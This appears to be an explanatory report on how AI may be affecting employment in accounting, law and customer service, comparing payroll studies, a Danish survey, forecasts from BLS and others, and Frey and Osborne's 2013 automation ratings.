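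ADP's clients also differ from American employers in general. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. But in professional services, information and finance, the gap was similar in both sources, at 23 points in the payroll sample and 21 in the survey. Law and accounting firms are in that group, so the payroll figures are probably a better guide to them than to the whole economy.

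#### Delegating and collaborating

One result is more direct evidence that AI is the cause. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks, and separates conversations in which they hand over a whole task from those in which they work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell about 10 percent more in occupations where the share of tasks handed over was one standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) higher. The share of collaborative use made no clear difference to young people's employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where that share was high.

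Interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. Customer service representatives and accountants are both among the occupations whose tasks users most often hand over to Claude. But the figures are based on what people ask for, not who asks, so a shopkeeper who has Claude categorise her expenses may count towards accounting.

### Danish workers and their pay

Payroll records from ADP do not identify which employers use AI, but the Danish study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does, by combining surveys with official records of pay and hours. The surveys, conducted in late 2024, covered about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. All worked in one of 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, customer support specialists, office clerks and legal professionals.

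The economists compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Users earned 4 to 9 percent more than non-users, but the gap was already that large before the release, so chatbots didn't create it. Since then, average earnings and hours have changed by almost the same amount in both groups, and the study rules out an effect larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day.

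Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces. About 43 percent encouraged employees to use chatbots, and total hours at these workplaces changed by the same amount as elsewhere, again to within 2 percent. People who had worked at them before ChatGPT's release did not lose hours either, whether they stayed or left.

Young Danes have lost ground in customer support, legal work and some other occupations exposed to AI, much as young Americans have. But their share of jobs fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at the rest. The study rules out an effect on that share larger than a third of a percentage point. Because young workers hold only about 8 percent of the jobs, an effect of that size would equal about 4 percent of their jobs. Even if it occurred at every workplace that encouraged chatbots, it would explain less than a quarter of the overall fall in young workers'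 share.

The effects were small partly because users spent the time they saved on other work, as 85 percent of them reported. Some of that work was new, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. An employer that finds new tasks for its staff gets more done without needing fewer people, at least for a while.

The results for individual occupations are much less precise. They show no clear effect on accountants, support staff or legal professionals, but they can't rule out a moderate one. The records also end in December 2024, and the survey covered chatbots that employees use. A company that buys an AI agent to answer its customers may have no reason to encourage its remaining representatives to use a chatbot, so the study could miss the kind of substitution that threatens call-centre jobs most.

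### Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't

An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger reached a different conclusion. It found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The fall was concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. These firms' advertisements for junior jobs also listed fewer tasks that AI can do, which high interest rates or a tax change would not explain.

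The two studies define adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger look for firms that advertise jobs requiring generative AI skills, while Humlum and Vestergaard ask employees whether their employer encourages the use of chatbots. A firm that hires AI specialists has probably adopted AI more extensively than one that encourages its staff to try ChatGPT, so it may have changed more jobs. It may also have paid for the specialists by hiring fewer beginners, which would reduce the number of junior jobs even if AI did none of the beginners' work.

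Evidence from other sources is mixed. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and by less elsewhere. The technology industry is concentrated in some of those states, so the larger fall there may partly reflect the industry's earlier hiring boom. Researchers in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard report that, in a survey of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, most used AI but saw little effect on employment.

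Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can miss an effect of AI on jobs. Imagine two accounting firms that each employ ten beginners. One buys AI software, and the other expects to buy it next year. Neither wants to train people it may not need, so each lets two beginners leave without replacing them. The comparison would show no difference between the firms, although AI led to the loss of four jobs. If the firm with AI instead wins clients from the other and hires two people whom the other lets go, the comparison would make AI appear to create jobs, although the total hasn't changed.

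### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the results cover different groups of workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the payroll sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A 19 percent shortfall in this group's jobs is therefore less than 1 percent of total employment. A study that averages over all ages could easily report no effect, even if the payroll figures are right and AI caused the whole shortfall.

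Studies that follow people who already have jobs also miss the main change in the American data. A graduate whom no accounting firm hires has no earlier accounting salary to compare with her current pay, and she may appear in the records as a shop assistant or not at all. Humlum and Vestergaard avoid this problem when they compare workplaces, because that comparison covers hiring, but not when they compare individual users.

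The Danish and American results probably differ more because of timing than because of nationality. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, and Danes took up chatbots about as quickly. But the Danish records stop 18 months before the American ones. With the strictest adjustments, the American decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI. The Danish study therefore covers only the first year or so in which the American data show a clear effect, and AI agents have improved greatly since then.

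The choice of data can reverse a result. Using online professional profiles and defining juniors by their role, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work, not AI, explained the fall in junior hiring, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with payroll records, defined juniors by age, and found the opposite.

Exposure scores also don't separate substitution from augmentation. If employment falls by 10 percent in one highly exposed occupation and grows by 10 percent in another of the same size, the average effect of exposure is zero, although AI may have caused both changes.

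#### How much a finding of no effect rules out

The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure to AI and total employment in the United States. Meng and Chen examined how large a job loss such a result can rule out. Surveys suggest that American workers use generative AI for 4 to 6 percent of their work hours and save about 2 percent of their hours by doing so, or roughly 0.36 hours per hour of use. If employers had used all the saved time to cut jobs, employment would have fallen by about 0.36 percent for every 1 percent of work time done with AI.

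When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison, the margin of error allowed a fall of up to 0.39 percent. The data are consistent with no job losses, but also with employers having cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. The calculation assumes, among other things, that people use AI in proportion to their occupation's exposure. It does not show that any jobs disappeared, but it does show that the Budget Lab's finding of "no effect" is weak evidence against losses of the size expected at current levels of use.

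### Missing white-collar jobs

RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, Axios reported in November 2026. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they point to AI as a possible cause.

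The size of such a gap depends heavily on the trend. Suppose an industry had 1,000 jobs in 2019 and 1,100 in 2026. If it had been growing by 2 percent a year before the pandemic, it would have reached 1,149 jobs in 2026 on that trend, so 49 are missing. If it had been growing by 1.5 percent, it would have reached 1,110, so only 10 are missing. Both rates might be reasonable estimates for the same industry, depending on which years the researcher uses.

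Even a perfectly measured gap between white-collar employment and its trend would include the effects of everything that has changed since the trend began. If employment was on trend in April 2023, 700,000 of the 1.5 million missing jobs reflect a fall in employment and the other 800,000 reflect growth that didn't happen. If employment was above trend after the hiring boom, part of the fall was a return to trend. High interest rates, offshoring and AI could each have stopped the growth, and the gap would be the same size whichever was responsible.

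The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the loss of office jobs since late 2022 to companies correcting their overhiring, streamlining their operations and automating more work, partly with AI. These causes can reinforce each other. For example, a company that has hired too many people has a good reason to try AI before it fills the next vacancy.

### Separating AI from offshoring in call centres

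For customer service representatives, offshoring is the hardest rival explanation to test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers fared worse in occupations exposed to AI even where people can't work from home, which suggests that offshoring isn't the only cause. But the classification they used treats bookkeeping as work that people can't do from home, although companies send it abroad. Representatives can also do most of their work from anywhere with a phone line, so results for occupations that can't be done from home are weak evidence about them.

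American payroll records alone can't show whether AI caused a fall in employment. Suppose a company's American representatives provide all 1,000 hours of help its customers need each week, and a year later they work only 600 hours a week. At least three different changes could have caused the fall.

| What changed | American hours | Hours abroad | All human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI took 40 percent of the work | 600 | 0 | 600 |
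| 40 percent of the work went abroad | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| AI took 20 percent, and a quarter of the rest went abroad | 600 | 200 | 800 |

To tell these apart, researchers would need the hours staff spend on each client's calls in every country, including at outsourced call centres. They would also need the number of customers who made contact, because hours can fall when a company fixes the fault customers were calling about. Call-centre software already records most of this, but the data belongs to the companies and their suppliers.

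Knowing when each AI agent was introduced would help most in separating the effect of AI from that of offshoring. Companies often introduce an agent in one language or for one kind of request before extending it. If an agent starts answering Spanish billing questions in March and German ones in September, researchers can check whether human hours fell first in the Spanish queue and six months later in the German one. If the work moved to Manila, the fall in hours would usually follow the dates in the outsourcing contract instead. Researchers can also look at work that has to stay in the country, such as some government contracts. If jobs disappear there as fast as elsewhere, offshoring cannot be the reason.

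Some job losses would still have two causes, AI and offshoring. When translation software lets an English-speaking representative in the Philippines take over calls from a Spanish-speaking representative in Texas, the job appears in the records as moved abroad, but the company could not have moved it without AI.

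## What forecasters expect and how earlier forecasts fared

To forecast the number of jobs in 2035, forecasters have to assume how fast technology will change, and much of their disagreement comes from that assumption. They don't need to separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring, because a job lost to either lowers the total.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the most detailed projections, with a new edition every year that looks ten years ahead. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* (August 2026) projects that the United States will have 141,800 fewer customer service representatives in 2035 than in 2025, a fall of 5.3 percent, and 85,600 fewer bookkeeping clerks, a fall of 5.6 percent, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent. The same edition projects that employment of lawyers will grow by 5 percent, according to The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace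 Lawyers?* (2026).

The figures here for accountants and paralegals are a year older and cover 2024 to 2034. In its profiles of the two occupations, the Bureau projected 5 percent job growth for accountants and only 600 extra jobs for paralegals over the decade, which is almost no change.

### How the Bureau makes its projections

BLS first projects the labour force and the economy as a whole, then employment in each of about 300 industries. It divides each industry's jobs among about 800 occupations, using the share of the industry's staff that each occupation makes up. If *E*ᵢ is employment in industry *i* and *s* is an occupation's share of it, the occupation's total is

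$$E_{\text{occupation}}=\sum_i E_i\,s_i$$

In BLS projections, AI can affect both an industry's total jobs and the share held by customer service representatives, but it affects representatives mostly through their share. If an industry will have a million jobs and BLS lowers the representatives' share from 10 percent to 9, it projects 10,000 fewer of them. Across the whole economy, representatives held 1.57 percent of jobs in 2025, and BLS projects 1.43 percent in 2035. If they kept their 2025 share, there would be about 235,000 more of them in 2035 than BLS projects.

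Past trends largely determine how much a share changes. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that staff adjust the trends for a new technology only when they have convincing evidence, and that they keep those adjustments conservative. Staff used published exposure scores to decide which occupations to research, according to BLS slides on the National Academies' website. A high score therefore brings an occupation to their attention but does not set its projection.

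The Bureau of Labor Statistics' own exposure categories are also a poor guide to its job projections. TechInformed points out that customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top exposure category, but the Bureau projects a 5 percent fall in jobs for representatives and growth of nearly 4 percent for web developers.

In its projections, BLS assumes that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, and warns that if it advances much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It also assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035, so if AI eliminated a million office jobs, the method would place roughly as many people in other work. The projected 3.5 percent growth in total employment is therefore not evidence against mass unemployment.

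BLS's reliance on past data also affects which occupations have the worst outlook. It projects that employment will fall 34 percent for word processors and typists, 26 percent for data entry keyers and 16 percent for payroll clerks. Ordinary software has been taking over that work for decades, so the decline is already in the data. BLS projects a much smaller fall for customer service representatives, although it expects AI to handle more of their conversations.

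The outlook for office and administrative jobs as a whole hardly changed over a year of rapid AI progress. The BLS projected a decline of 3.9 percent in its 2024 to 2034 edition and 4.0 percent in the next edition.

### Other forecasts

Forecasters can disagree about whether an occupation will grow or shrink. UPCEA and Lightcast's *Jobs of the Future and the Present* (2024), a report on accounting careers, projected 9 percent more accountants and 1 percent more bookkeeping clerks by 2034, with the clerks gaining about 19,000 jobs. But the number of clerks fell by about 82,000 in the year to May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey.

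The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* surveyed more than 1,000 large employers about their plans and estimated that 170 million jobs would be created worldwide by 2030 and 92 million would disappear, with bookkeeping and payroll clerks among the largest losses. These totals also reflect other causes, such as ageing populations and the shift to clean energy, so they are not estimates of AI's effect. The employers surveyed also know less about jobs at firms that don't exist yet than about their own plans.

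Gartner predicts that half the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. In the survey that Gibson describes, 21 percent of organisations had made such cuts, so about 10.5 percent would have to rehire for the prediction to come true. Seven percent already had, and another 11 percent planned to within 18 months, so the prediction will probably hold if most of these organisations made their cuts because of AI.

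Even if half the companies that cut staff later rehire, as Gartner predicted, most of the lost jobs might not return. If ten companies each cut 100 representatives and five of them later rehire 20 each, only 100 of the 1,000 jobs come back.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, has the fastest timeline. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

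| Forecaster and date | Method | Period | What it counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS, August 2026 | Past trends, cautiously adjusted | 2025–35 | US jobs | Representatives −5.3%, bookkeeping clerks −5.6%, lawyers +5% |
| BLS, previous edition | The same | 2024–34 | US jobs | Accountants +5%, lawyers +4%, paralegals no change |
| UPCEA and Lightcast, September 2024 | Labour-market data | 2024–34 | US jobs | Accountants +9%, bookkeeping clerks +1% |
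| World Economic Forum, January 2025 | Employer survey | 2025–30 | Jobs worldwide, all causes | 92 million lost, 170 million created |
| Gartner, repeated in November 2026 | Analysts' prediction | By 2027 | Companies that cut support staff because of AI | Half will rehire |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Estimates of AI progress | Before 2028 | What AI can do | 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks |

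### What the fast timeline would mean for these jobs

The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts what AI will be able to do, so estimating the effect on jobs also requires an assumption about employers. Suppose such AI arrives at the end of 2027 and employers stop replacing customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that about 11 percent of representatives leave the occupation each year. It expects departures among clerks to create 144,100 openings a year, or about 9 percent of clerk jobs.

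If people kept leaving at those rates for seven years, with no hiring and no layoffs, the number of representatives would fall by about 55 percent by the end of 2034 and the number of clerks by about half. Those losses are roughly ten times what the BLS projects.

Even a small chance of the fast path raises the expected job loss. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that 55 percent of representatives' jobs are lost, and that the BLS projection of a 5.3 percent loss is right otherwise. The expected loss is then about 10 percent (0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5.3), nearly twice the BLS projection.

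Licensing rules would give lawyers and auditors some protection even from AI that outperformed every expert, but would protect their junior staff much less.

There are good reasons to doubt that employers would move this fast. They have to connect the software to old databases, settle who pays for mistakes and persuade customers to use it. The timeline could also move back again. Before the November update, even the author who expected AI of this kind soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update moved the forecast a long way, mainly because of one estimate that AI is already speeding up a single laboratory's research.

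### Frey and Osborne's 94 percent

The best-known earlier forecast is *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model relating those judgements to the skills each job requires, such as persuasion, originality and finger dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Their estimate for accountants and auditors was 94 percent.

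The table compares their ratings with the Bureau's job counts for 2012 and the latest year given earlier (2025 for representatives and clerks, 2024 for the others).

| Occupation | Probability of being automatable | US jobs, 2012 | Latest count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 1,800,000 | 1,532,400 | −15% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | 1,275,000 | 1,579,800 | +24% |
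| Paralegals | 94% | 277,000 | 376,200 | +36% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 2,363,000 | 2,666,000 | +13% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 760,000 | 864,800 | +14% |

Frey and Osborne's ratings would have been a poor guide to choosing a career. Employment of paralegals, who had a risk rating of 94 percent, grew more than twice as fast as that of lawyers, who seemed almost safe. But Frey and Osborne were right to worry about bookkeeping clerks. BLS was too optimistic at the time, projecting that clerks' jobs would grow by 11 percent between 2012 and 2022.

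The growth in accounting does not prove that today's forecasts are wrong. Frey and Osborne estimated how likely it was that machines could do a job, "perhaps" within a decade or two, and the second decade runs until 2033. They did not predict how many accountants there would be. Their 94 percent figure is the probability that machines could do accountants' work, though people often misread it as the share of accountants who would lose their jobs.

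The technology has also changed since 2013, when the researchers had to imagine machines that could prepare a tax return or review a contract. Today's tests measure how well existing models do this work. The rise in accountants' jobs from 1.28 million to 1.58 million could have happened mainly because the machines came late, which would offer little reassurance now that they are here. It would be more reassuring if the jobs lasted because clients wanted more accounting or somebody had to take responsibility for it.

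The episode undermines the inference from "a machine can do this work" to "fewer people will do it". Levanon's comparison with recent job growth suggests that today's exposure rankings have the same weakness.

Earlier ratings of automation risk look more accurate across many occupations than for accountants alone. Kristen Broady, in slides published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared such ratings with later employment. On average, jobs declined in the high- and moderate-risk groups and increased in the low-risk group, though each group contained large gains and large losses. However, the occupations to which current AI applies most grew overall between 2019 and 2024. That growth is weak evidence of how AI agents will affect jobs, because agents were not yet common.

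### The Bureau's own record

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has sometimes been right to ignore excitement about a technology. In the 2010s it did not adjust its employment projections for self-driving trucks, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) reports that the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

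Their other example is a projection that correctly predicted a decline but underestimated its size. When digital cameras began to replace film, BLS projected that the number of people who process photographs would fall by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, although the job counts did not yet show a decline. Employment fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. BLS had expected about 66,000 jobs to remain, more than twice as many as did.

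AI agents could follow either example. Like digital cameras, they are already on sale and doing the work. But digital cameras could replace film for nearly every photograph, whereas AI agents still pass some customers to a person. Machovec and colleagues argued that a similar limit applies to lawyers, because somebody has to review the software's output and clients may prefer advice from a person. They expected AI to affect paralegals more. In the edition they described, paralegal jobs were projected to grow by only 1.2 percent between 2023 and 2033, but the number of paralegals rose by 7 percent in the year to May 2025 alone.

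Customer service representatives lost 130,180 jobs in the year to May 2025, almost as many as the 141,800 that BLS projects they will lose over the whole decade to 2035. The two figures come from different series, since the projections include the self-employed and the employer survey used for the one-year figure does not. The projections also start from the 2025 level, so most of the 130,180 fall is not part of the 141,800.

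BLS's projection implies that the decline in representatives will slow from 4.8 percent a year to about 0.5 percent. That could happen if much of the recent fall was a correction after the pandemic hiring boom. The household survey also found almost no fall in full-time representatives in 2025. If the 4.8 percent rate continued, the occupation would shrink by 39 percent in ten years. Even at 3 percent a year, there would be fewer representatives by 2027 than BLS projects for 2035.
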